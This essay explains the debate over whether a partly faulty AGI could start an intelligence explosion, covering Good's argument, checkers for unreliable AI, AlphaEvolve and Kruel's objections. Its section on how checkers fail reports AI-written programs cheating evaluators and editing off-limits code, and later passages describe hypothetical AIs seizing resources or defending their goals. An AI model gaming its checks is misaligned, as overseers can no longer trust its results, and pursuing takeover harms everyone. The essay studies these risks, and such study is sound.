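# Could a partly faulty AGI start an intelligence explosion, and would an AI that only answers questions prevent it?

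## What AGI, an intelligence explosion and an Oracle AI are

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described the idea in a lecture in the late 1950s and named it a few years later. Many discussions still start from his version, in which the machine that sets off the explosion thinks better than any human about everything. The first general-purpose AI able to do research may be much less capable than that. It may often be right but still make mistakes, including some that nobody notices. People who accept Good's reasoning still disagree about whether such an AI could set off an explosion.

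### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From there the argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine beats every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
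4. Those machines are better designers again, and the same reasoning applies to them.

Good believed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make.

Such a machine would be a better designer than people almost by definition. If people could build it, it should be able to build something better still. It is less obvious that the gains would stay as large. Suppose each generation of machines adds only half as much improvement as the one before. The improvements then go on forever, but their total never exceeds twice the first one. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about how much each gain in intelligence improves the machines that follow. The philosopher David Chalmers called this premise the proportionality thesis,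 which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the size of these returns as the main open problem in the subject.

His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. Such a reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it relied on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed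 of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns. An AI that can rewrite its own software has shorter rounds of improvement than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky chose uranium because he wanted a simple process to begin with, not because he claims that minds behave like it. The analogy can also cover unreliability. An AI whose attempts at improvement often fail resembles a pile that leaks neutrons. The failures lower its k, but an intelligence explosion is still possible if k stays above 1.

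Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's quotation of the passage ends just before these words, although he discusses the goals of AI systems separately a few pages later. Good's condition is about how the machine will use its abilities, whereas the argument before it is only about what the machine can do.

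Good (1959) was already worried about this in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of an IBM lecture. He wrote that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He did not think that an unwilling machine would delay progress for long. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable.

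### The machine that Good passed over

Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine that already works superbly, and he had little to say about anything less. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. He gave only that one sentence to the whole range between a machine roughly as clever as a person and a machine far cleverer than everybody.

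In his 1959 lecture, Good had set a lower threshold, a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. He guessed that it might cost 100 million dollars but did not say how good it had to be. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a critical size, in which case the interval between having no very good machine and having a great many superb ones would be very short. That now looks wrong, because AI systems that fall far short of his ultraintelligent machine have been in everyday use for years. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen, but his argument does not depend on the date.

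Good expected the best intellectual work before ultraintelligence to come from people and machines working closely together. People would supply imagination, and machines would supply speed and accuracy in routine calculation. He took the accuracy for granted, which was reasonable with the computers of 1965. Present AI systems do not fit this division of labour, because they easily produce ideas, prose and program code but make mistakes that a pocket calculator would not.

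Good did consider unreliable parts. He noted that the brain is extremely efficient even though its neurons are not fully reliable, and he attributed this partly to redundancy, the duplication that lets a system keep working when some of its components fail. But his argument still needs a thinker that is dependable as a whole, which a brain can be even when its neurons are unreliable.

This leaves open what happens if the first machine able to do AI research is weaker and less reliable than Good's. Yudkowsky calls Good's starting point "sufficient, but far more than necessary", but the claim that the threshold is much lower needs its own argument. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, Sotala and a co-author predict that a team willing to use imperfect rules of thumb will reach general AI before a team that waits for a perfect theory. If they are right, the first such machine will probably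 be messy.

### AGI and recursive self-improvement

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, including AI research. This is a much lower standard than ultraintelligence, because an AGI need not be better than the best people at anything and may be unable to do some kinds of work at all.

Definitions of AGI differ on how reliable it must be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's paper, reserves the term for a machine that could adapt to a very wide range of situations and "consistently" achieve its goals in them. Its model is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, but with the whole world in place of the chessboard. On that definition, an unreliable AGI is nearly a contradiction in terms, and a faulty AGI could not start an explosion because it would not count as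 an AGI. It seems better not to settle the question by definition. A minimally reliable AGI has the breadth without the consistency. It succeeds often enough to contribute to AI research, but fails too often, or in the wrong ways, for anyone to trust it unchecked.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI helps produce a better AI, which then does the same. It is recursive because the gains from one round go into the next. One case is a single program changing its own code. Yudkowsky also counts an AI that writes a successor, one that builds a better chip factory, and one that earns money and buys more computer time. Many AIs may take part, and people may do some of the work.

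A loop of this kind need not explode. Programmers use a tool called an optimising compiler to make other programs run faster, and since the compiler is itself a program, they can run it on itself. Yudkowsky mentions that doing this over and over does not produce a runaway. In terms of k, he distinguishes three possible outcomes:

- In a *fizzle*, k is below 1. Each round of improvement makes the next one harder to pay for, and progress soon peters out.
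- In a *combustion*, k is a little above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and other mental work, and growth speeds up over a period in which people have some chance to react.
- In an *explosion*, k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, so that an AI can improve itself a great deal before anyone has built it new hardware.

All three involve AI that helps to improve AI. AI already writes code for AI laboratories, so part of a loop exists, but this does not show which of these outcomes it leads to.

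### Agents and Oracles

An agent is an AI that takes actions towards a goal, for example by running code. An Oracle AI is designed to affect the world only by answering questions. Suppose an engineer wants a training program to run faster. If she asks an Oracle, it suggests a change, and she decides whether to make it. An agent given the same request would open the file, make the change, run the program and try again if the result was poor.

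The word "Oracle" describes how a system affects the world, not how intelligent it is or whether its answers are correct. An Oracle could in principle know as much about machine design as Good's ultraintelligent machine. There are several designs for restricting a system to answering questions, but in all of them a person, rather than the system, acts on the answers. Good's condition that the machine tell us how to keep it under control comes close to this, since the machine would be answering a question.

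A small change can turn an Oracle into an agent. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a system that can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. If it only reports its answers, it makes no paperclips. But if those answers are fed to a robot's motors, or to anything else that carries them out automatically, the combined system is an agent that makes paperclips, and an effective one if the answers are good. Yudkowsky uses the example to show that great ability can go with almost any goal. It also implies that an Oracle remains an Oracle only as long as nobody connects it to something that automatically acts on its answers.

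### Two meanings of "faulty"

A capability fault is a defect that makes a system fail at the task it attempts. A navigation program that crashes halfway through a journey has one. The driver notices the failure at once and gets no more help from the program.

A goal fault is a defect that makes a system pursue something other than what its makers intended, perhaps very well. For example, a navigation program might take every request for Portland to mean the city in Maine, when the driver wants the one in Oregon. The program never crashes, avoids traffic, announces each turn in good time and finds the best route, but the route leads to the wrong city.

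Making the first program more capable fixes it, because once it stops crashing it is a good navigation program. Giving the second program faster route-finding and fresher traffic reports only gets the driver to Maine sooner. The first fault is also easier for a checker to catch. A checker is any test, proof verifier or human review used to decide whether to accept an AI's proposed change or answer. Almost any test will detect a crash, but a test that checks only whether the roads exist and the journey is quick will pass the route to Maine.

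The two kinds of fault are not always easy to separate. If the driver says "Austin" and the speech recognition software transcribes it as "Boston", the software has a capability fault, but the route-finder then efficiently plans a route to the wrong place. An error in one part of a system can become a wrong goal for the rest. A system can also have both kinds of fault at once.

Much of the disagreement about faulty AGI comes from using the word "faulty" for both kinds of fault. People who say that a seriously faulty AGI would never get as far as improving itself usually have something like the crash in mind, while those who say that a faulty AGI could improve itself all too well are often thinking of the trip to Maine. Both could be right, but the distinction doesn't settle the whole dispute. A minimally reliable AGI may have occasional capability faults, and whether it could keep the loop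 going despite them is an open question about k.

One main view is that a partly faulty AGI would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Another is that a seriously faulty design would not work, so an explosion would require a sound one. A third is a proposal to build Oracles, AIs that only answer questions. The disagreement is mainly about whether a system can work well while pursuing the wrong goal, whether errors build up or get corrected as a system improves itself, how reliable AI must be at AI research to speed it up, and whether an Oracle could still start an explosion.

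## The case that a partly faulty AGI would be enough

People who think a partly faulty AGI could start an intelligence explosion argue that an AI needs less ability to do so than Good supposed, that careless projects will probably build such an AI before careful ones do, and that testing can make up for its mistakes.

### How capable the AI must be

In a section headed "Minimal Conditions to Spark an Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky compares designers by how intelligent they are and by how many designs they try. Natural selection is at one extreme. It works by random mutation, recombination and the survival of whatever reproduces best, with no foresight or abstract ideas. It could never write a computer science paper, but it produced people who can. So a process can design intelligence without having any, provided that it tries enough designs. By one estimate, natural selection went through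 between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before humans appeared, and the true number is higher if life also began on many other planets without producing intelligence.

Human engineers try far fewer designs than evolution does. Yet in a tiny fraction of the time, they have built wheeled vehicles that outrun the cheetah and a rocket, the Saturn V, that outflies the falcon. By 2013, after about sixty years of AI research, neither engineers nor programs had started an intelligence explosion. Genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection by mutating designs and keeping the best, could produce an interesting radio antenna but nothing close to a spider's brain.

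Yudkowsky argues that the gap between natural selection and a human computer scientist is large, so an AI might be much more efficient than the first and still much less intelligent than the second. Its improvements would be worse than the scientist's, but it would make many more of them. It could also use each improvement in its search for the next, which natural selection never could. After *Homo erectus* evolved, genes kept mutating at random, and the intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in designing the brains that followed.

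On this account, the AI does not have to surpass people at everything. It might be very good at computer science and poor at charming or manipulating people. It may not even have to match the best human computer scientists. Yudkowsky sets an upper limit on the ability needed with what he calls a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science further, and along more lines at once, than any earlier designer. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people couldn't either, and there would be no explosion. His median estimate is that an explosion takes significantly less than this but much more than an improved optimising compiler or genetic algorithm. He admits the estimate comes mostly from ignorance.

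Every so often, someone builds a system with a combination of intelligence and amount of search that no earlier system matched. None has started an intelligence explosion, so he gives the next one much less than a 50% chance of doing so, but he thinks it much more likely that one of them will in the coming decades. He appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it happens next time is 1 in n + 2. After ten such systems without an explosion, the rule gives about 8% for the eleventh and about 48% for at least one explosion among the next ten. But it would give the same figures for anything that had failed to happen ten times, including things that are impossible, so it provides little more than a reason not to rule out an early explosion.

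Yudkowsky also takes the opposite possibility seriously. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Perhaps an AI below the level of a working computer scientist would be just as useless at redesigning AI, unless it had more computing power than anybody can afford. Human researchers would then have to keep improving the AI themselves until it could do computer science about as well as they can. The example of natural selection does not rule this out, because natural selection had that much brute force. But the objection is weaker against an AGI, which by definition can do AI research. A minimally reliable AGI has the ability that mice lack, but it makes too many mistakes.

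### Why a messy design might come first

Even if the threshold is low, a careful project might be the first to cross it. Sotala and his co-author, Joshua Fox, predicted in 2013 that this would not happen. They were criticising the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which planned to develop a complete theory of safe AI and then build the AI before anyone else built one. Other people were already working on designs such as OpenCog, a big, messy system that deliberately combines many imperfect techniques. Teams like these do not have to prove that their AI is safe, which Fox and Sotala thought gave them a "decisive lead".

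People at the institute replied that safety has to be part of the basic architecture. The decisions it requires are ones that any AGI builder has to make, they said, so research on safety would also give them a head start on building the AI. Fox and Sotala answered that even a finished theory leaves most of the engineering to do. Their example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent. Researchers have made toy programs based on it, but any practical version has to differ greatly from the mathematics. The proof of safety might also contain a mistake. The careful team would therefore end up with a compromised machine too, and would finish it later.

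Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, conceded part of this in a footnote. A careful project might require its AI to prove that each change to itself is correct, and he called the resulting delay a "significant handicap" even for a project with more hardware or smarter researchers. In a comment under Fox and Sotala's essay, he disagreed with them about whether improvised safety measures could work, because he thought small risks to an AI's goals would add up over many self-modifications. He wrote that he did not know how to make a "self-modifying heuristic soup" friendly while it was exploding, but he did not deny that it could explode. Fox and Sotala said that nobody knew whether a rapid takeoff would soon follow the first AGI.

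Most messy designs may fail, but only one has to work well enough, so the number of attempts also matters. If twenty independent projects each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Real projects are not independent, because they copy one another's methods. If all twenty are missing the same idea, they will all fail. In the extreme case, where the projects either all succeed or all fail, the chance of any success is still only 10%.

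Being first matters more if the leader pulls away quickly. Yudkowsky describes a case in which a lead of seven days grows into a gap that no rival can close, so any faults in the leading AI would affect everyone. In the opposite case, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, AI projects trade improvements so freely that none of them can have an intelligence explosion alone. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first case because he expected large returns from self-improvement, though he granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing ideas.

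A project can save time by skipping the proof that its AI is safe, but skipping the tests that show whether a change works would save little, because the project would soon be building on changes that don't work. A project that is careless only about its AI's goals therefore has an advantage in the race over one that is careless about everything.

### What a checker can do for an unreliable AI

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if something else sorts its good ideas from its bad ones. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to its own software, of which 50 help, 200 do harm, and 750 do nothing. The team drops the 750 that do nothing. If it accepted all the others, four in five of them would make the system worse. The table shows what happens when a checker decides which of those 250 changes to accept.

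| Situation | Helpful changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Checker passes 90% of helpful and 2% of harmful changes | 45 | 4 | 92% |
| Checker passes 90% of helpful and 30% of harmful changes | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| The same leaky checker, with an AI that has twice as many helpful ideas | 90 | 60 | 60% |

The AI in the second row is no better than the AI in the first, so all of the improvement comes from the checker. The ratio of helpful to harmful changes that get through equals the ratio among the AI's proposals, here 1 to 4, multiplied by the ratio of the checker's pass rates for the two kinds. The strict checker is 45 times as likely to pass a helpful change as a harmful one, which turns 1 to 4 into about 11 to 1. The leaky checker is only 3 times as likely, so more harmful changes than helpful ones get through. The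 strict setup therefore relies on the checker, rather than the AI, to be reliable. To do as well with the leaky checker, the AI would need helpful ideas 75% of the time instead of 5%.

The amount of damage from harmful changes and the time spent checking matter as well as the share of helpful changes. With the strict checker, a harmful change would have to do about eleven times as much damage as a helpful change does good before the changes caused a net loss. That margin is comfortable for changes to a program's speed, but less so for changes to its goals. The checker also has to run about 22 times for each helpful change it accepts. This hardly matters if each check takes a minute, but if each check requires training a large model for a month, the AI will need a lot of hardware or a lot of time.

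Natural selection is an extreme case of this arrangement. The proposals were random mutations, but the check was whether an organism survived and reproduced in the real world, so a mutation could not pass by only appearing to work in a simulation.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has built a system of this kind and used it to improve its own AI. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a program that improves other programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a first version of the program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any new version and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

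1. It picks a program from its database, along with some others that may give useful ideas.
2. It puts these into a prompt for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asks for specific edits.
3. It applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the result.
4. It stores the new program with its score, so that promising programs can become the starting point for later ones.

AlphaEvolve used two versions of Gemini 2.0, a fast one that supplied many ideas and a stronger one that supplied fewer but better ones. It runs new programs through easy tests first and gives harder tests only to those that do well, which saves computing time. Evaluating a single program can still take around 100 hours of computing. An earlier system called FunSearch used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Novikov and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve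 did worse on two mathematical problems when every prompt started again from the original program. On one of those problems, it also did worse with a single small model, so the quality of the proposer matters even with a good checker.

Google checked each of the gains in its own computing in a different way. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. The rule ranks only machines that the existing software has identified as able to run the job, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but cannot put a job on a machine that can't run it. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then across Google's whole fleet, where it recovers on average 0.7% of all computing resources.

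AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini into smaller blocks, which changes their speed but not the mathematics. Novikov and colleagues used half of the realistic cases for the search and the other half for testing. The operation ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. They report that AlphaEvolve reduced several months of engineering work to days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original engineering time as weeks.

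AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a core calculation in most language models, by 32%. An automatic test compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. Chip designers checked a small simplification that AlphaEvolve proposed for a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Google's other design tools found the same simplification independently.

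This supports the argument about checking, because Gemini 2.0 was fallible and still helped to shorten Gemini's training. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that improvements take months to feed back into the next version. Ten successive cuts of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%. Even if AlphaEvolve could find such a cut every few months, progress would be far too slow for what Yudkowsky calls an explosion.

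A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models. Google DeepMind chose these successes and gave no count of the failures, but they suggest that the first results were not a fluke.

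Google has since made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, as Beyer (2026) announced in July in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts, while the design of the evaluator depends on the customer's problem.

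Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on anything that only Google has. Some researchers also let the AI agent itself change, along with the programs it writes. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) mentions SICA, in which a single agent edits its own code, and HyperAgents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. The paper's own system leaves the coding agent fixed and improves only the guidance and skills that the agent uses, in rounds of only 40 to 60 minutes. Improving an agent, or the guidance and skills it uses, is much closer to recursive self-improvement than speeding up matrix multiplication is.

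### How checkers fail

In the worked example, the checker lets through a fixed share of harmful changes. In a system that searches for high scores, that share can grow, because a program that fools the checker gets a high score and is then used to generate more programs. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Reward hacking was a common failure in a three-month study for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), in which 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One mathematician remarked that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". Having a second AI check for known loopholes before each experiment helped, but new ones still appeared.

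*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports experiments in which three of the five automatic scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling problem, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit. In another task, the program had to plan cheap transfers across a network, but the simulator took its prices from data the program had submitted. A plan could therefore pass at a fraction of its true cost, and rerunning the test did not expose the error because it gave the same wrong price.

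With exploits removed and costs equal, developing new programs from good ones beat asking for programs from scratch by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other three, all on one geometry problem, showed gains of 23% to 28%. For most of these tasks, progress came mostly from generating and testing many candidates, and building on earlier successes added little. This supports the argument about checkers but gives less support to the idea that improvements compound.

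The same problem has already appeared in work on AI systems themselves. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used an AI to write programs that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory. One program that did nothing passed the evaluation, which did not check whether the remaining entries fit in the memory allowance. A later program edited code that was supposed to be off limits, although nobody had told the AI so. Researchers also encountered reward hacking in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The improvement on the final test was smaller than they had expected from the scores during the search.

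The method is still useful, because the researchers noticed these failures and could discard the bad programs. But that made the researchers part of the checker. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) states that somebody has to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for each task.

### Which improvements a checker can judge

The case depends on having good checkers for the changes that matter. In each of the successes in Google's data centres and training runs, the program's job stayed the same, the aim was to do it faster or with less waste, and a computer could measure the result. Many improvements to AI are of this kind, and using less computing for these jobs leaves more for research. But such improvements are limited, because a calculation can only run as fast as the chip allows, however many versions of it an AI proposes.

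An explosion would probably also need changes that are harder to judge, such as a training method that makes the next AI a better researcher. A short test can show whether the new AI scores higher on known problems, but it can't easily show whether the AI will have better ideas over the next year, or whether its goals have shifted in a way that no test question reveals. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and they leave out tasks that require manual experiments.

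The natural reply is that an AI able to do research could also build and improve the checkers. One early version of this is the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), in which a second AI agent reads each program that passes the automatic test and excludes suspected cheats from the search. How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. The leaky checker in the earlier example passes 90% of helpful changes and 30% of harmful ones. If changes must pass two such checkers whose errors are independent, only 9% of harmful changes get through, and the helpful share of accepted changes rises from 43% to about 69%. If the two have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing, and two copies of the same language model are likely to share many blind spots.

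People can check the AI's work, as they did when they confirmed the FlashAttention code and the chip design. But human reviewers don't get faster when the AI does, so if every important change has to wait for them, their reading speed limits how fast the loop can run.

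## The case that a faulty design would not work

When part of a computer program is wrong, the program usually stops or prints nonsense. Between 2010 and 2012, Alexander Kruel based an objection on this, writing as XiXiDu on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He argued that if one mistake is often enough to stop an ordinary program, an AI complicated enough to redesign itself should fail even more easily, and an AI that doesn't work can't start an explosion.

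### Succeeding at the hard part and failing at the easy one

Kruel started from the claim that faulty software "usually fails to do its job". His opponents expected an AI to improve itself enormously and then do great harm because its makers had got its goal slightly wrong, for example by telling it to make paperclips without telling it when to stop. Kruel argued that the makers of such an AI must already have solved some very hard problems, because it has to find its own errors, measure whether a change has helped, and have some reason to go on improving. He found it odd to assume that people who could manage all this would then fail to set a limit, since he thought restraining the AI would be very easy.

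He also argued that the two tasks go together. An AI can't tell whether it is getting better at making paperclips unless it has a detailed description of what a paperclip is and what counts as making them efficiently. Whoever writes that description will probably also specify how many to make, how quickly, and with how much energy. According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, one of Kruel's posts, the makers of a dangerous paperclip AI would have to be capable enough to let it take over the universe, "yet forget, or fail to, define time, space and energy bounds". Any advanced design contains many restrictions, so he thought the harmless outcomes might far outnumber the one in which everything works except the instruction to stop. Commercial pressure also favors limits, because a company that sells answers would not let its AI spend all its resources on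 one calculation while other customers waited.

Other forum users replied that a goal can be precise and still have no limit. "Make as many paperclips as possible," for example, gives an AI something definite to measure. Kruel had asked in the same post why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter pointed out that one now had. DeepMind's AlphaZero did it in 2017 by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only measure of success. A very short specification can therefore lead to a lot of improvement. But the rules limited AlphaZero to legal moves on a board, and an AI that acts in the wider world does not have that kind of limit.

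The makers can also get a limit wrong. One commenter imagined an AI meant to make just 100 paperclips, whose goal in code is roughly to ensure that the universe contains 100 more paperclips than when it started. Nothing limits the effort it spends on guarding them, so it surrounds them with better and better defences. *Chaining the evil genie*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that limits don't have to be perfect. If the penalty for subjugating people outweighs what an AI would gain, it will choose another plan. That is a good answer for dangers the makers have thought of, but the paperclip AI breaks no written rule when it builds its defences.

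### Five premises that must all be true

In March 2012 Kruel listed what he thought had to be true before an AI would improve itself explosively:

1. Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. Dangerous self-improvement is the default outcome when people create an AGI.
5. People develop AGI quickly.

He had doubts about all of them. The difficulty of making new discoveries may grow faster than an AI's ability to make them. He compared intelligence to a searchlight that may have to reach much farther for each new discovery. A commenter added that designing circuits involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through many cities, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The commenter granted that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones.

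Kruel also thought that cleverness could not replace factories and experiments. If 100 leading scientists and military strategists travelled back to fight the Roman Empire with machine guns, he argued, they would run out of ammunition because they could not build the industry to make more. He used antimatter to illustrate the problem of economic feasibility. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but he estimated that producing that much would take two billion years.

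Suppose that the five premises are independent and each is 80% likely. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the conclusion is probably false even though each premise is probably true. Kruel expected the real chain to be longer, because defining terms such as "explosive recursive self-improvement" more exactly would reveal further requirements. With ten such premises, the chance falls to about 11%.

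Kruel's premises are connected, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible. If there is an 80% chance that fast self-improvement is economically feasible, there is an 80% chance that all three are true, and multiplying the three probabilities counts the same doubt three times. Correcting for this raises the 33% to about 51%.

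An explosion may not need the remaining two premises. It does not have to be the default outcome of building an AGI if somebody sets out to cause one. Kruel included quick development because a slow approach would let people learn from small mistakes, but speed affects how dangerous an explosion would be more than whether it could happen. His doubt that danger is the default has some academic support. Several theorems are supposed to show that AIs with a wide variety of goals would seek power, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such results. Even if those challenges succeed, AIs might still seek power.

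The case therefore depends mostly on whether fast self-improvement is feasible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the mathematics of the most explosive cases, in which growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date, and finds them harder to reach than recent models borrowed from economics had suggested. That supports Kruel's doubts about the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion. But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, which could still be very fast.

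Multiplying the probabilities of premises also misleads when several routes lead to the same result. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) consider the claim that vastly superhuman AI has a good chance of following human-level AI. In a draft, Luke Muehlhauser compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about in many ways. Three independent routes to an explosion, each with a 33% chance of success, would give about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds.

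Kruel answered this in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post from November 2011, with the example of a shopper named Mary. She may go to the supermarket because she is hungry, thirsty, or needs a coffee machine, and any one of these reasons is enough. But however many reasons she has, she will buy nothing if she has no money or the shop is shut. A commenter objected that logicians can rewrite any claim as either a list of alternatives or a list of requirements, so neither form makes it more probable.

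Both points are correct, and together they show the need to look for a requirement that every route shares. Every route to an intelligence explosion requires k, the return from each round of improvement, to stay above 1. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance of an explosion can't exceed 80%, however many projects there are.

In January 2011 Kruel added a note to *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, his earlier critique of the Singularity Institute, calling it outdated. In the discussion of faulty software, he also conceded that he had been using "AGI" to mean something weaker than his opponents did. He no longer found his argument compelling for an AI that already had goals, planning and foresight. He still expected a long series of weaker AGIs to come first, which would be unable to improve themselves much and would teach researchers about the dangers.

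### The first run

Forum users argued about that expectation in *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a thread about Geoff Anders of Leverage Research, who in 2011 spent three class sessions trying to convince his undergraduates that an AI would kill them all. One step in his argument was that an AGI with almost any goals would cause a catastrophe if it pursued them on a large enough scale. A commenter said the same reasoning would prove that computer programs crash, since almost all possible programs do. But programmers write programs for a purpose and keep the ones that work, rather than picking them at random.

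Another commenter replied that most programs do crash, but users rarely see it because programmers test and repair them first. One objection was that programmers might not get the chance to do this with a seed AI, the first program built to improve itself, because it would try to take over the world the first time anybody ran it. The response was that it would almost certainly crash quickly instead, and that its makers would go through many crippled versions before they had one good enough to be dangerous.

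A faulty design would probably fail on its first run, because many parts of a program have to work before it can improve itself, and in a new program they seldom all do. But someone in the thread argued that if the code has that many mistakes, it is "absurdly unlikely" that the first version whose intelligence works will also be safe.

By the time a program runs without crashing, debugging has removed far more of its capability faults than its goal faults. Each time it crashes, its programmers find the cause and fix it. After a hundred crashes, they have made a hundred repairs to the parts that make it run. But they may never have tested its goal, because a program that crashes in the first minute doesn't run long enough to pursue it.

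The best answer to this in the thread was that the first machine intelligences will be stupid. They will work well enough to show what is wrong with their goals but not well enough to do much damage, and by the time cleverer machines arrive, trustworthy ones will be available to help keep them in check. The first half of this prediction has come true. When programs cheated their evaluators in the AlphaEvolve experiments, the cheating exposed a fault of this kind in systems that could not do much harm. The second half is harder to rely on, since a repair that works in a weak system may not work in a stronger one.

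### Harmless ways of being wrong

A related argument is that most faults in an AI would be harmless. An AI that crashes or prints an endless string of ones endangers nobody. To do serious harm, an AI has to carry out a long series of difficult steps correctly, and a bug usually makes a system worse at that. One LessWrong commenter thought a bug was unlikely to leave a system able to do really complex things but pursuing the wrong goal.

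The reply in that discussion was that the system may have no bug, and people may instead have asked it for the wrong thing. There are many more wrong answers than right ones, and many of the wrong ones have flaws that are easy to miss.

Which kinds of fault get through testing matters more than how common each kind is. Suppose a team tries 1,000 faulty designs, of which 990 crash or print rubbish, such as an endless string of 1s, and 10 work well but pursue slightly the wrong goal. A faulty design picked at random is 99% likely to be harmless. But the harmless faults are easy to notice, so the team will throw away the 990 and keep working on the 10. Every faulty design it keeps will be of the rarer, more dangerous kind. The argument that a faulty design would not work holds only if such designs are so rare that nobody ever finds one.

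### Loosemore's incoherent AI

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014), a researcher at Wells College in New York State, argues for a different reason that the AI in the best-known warnings could not exist: its design contradicts itself. The title comes from a scenario in which an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another scenario, from Yudkowsky, programmers train an AI to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people, and once it is powerful enough it covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose work Yudkowsky was criticising, objected that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

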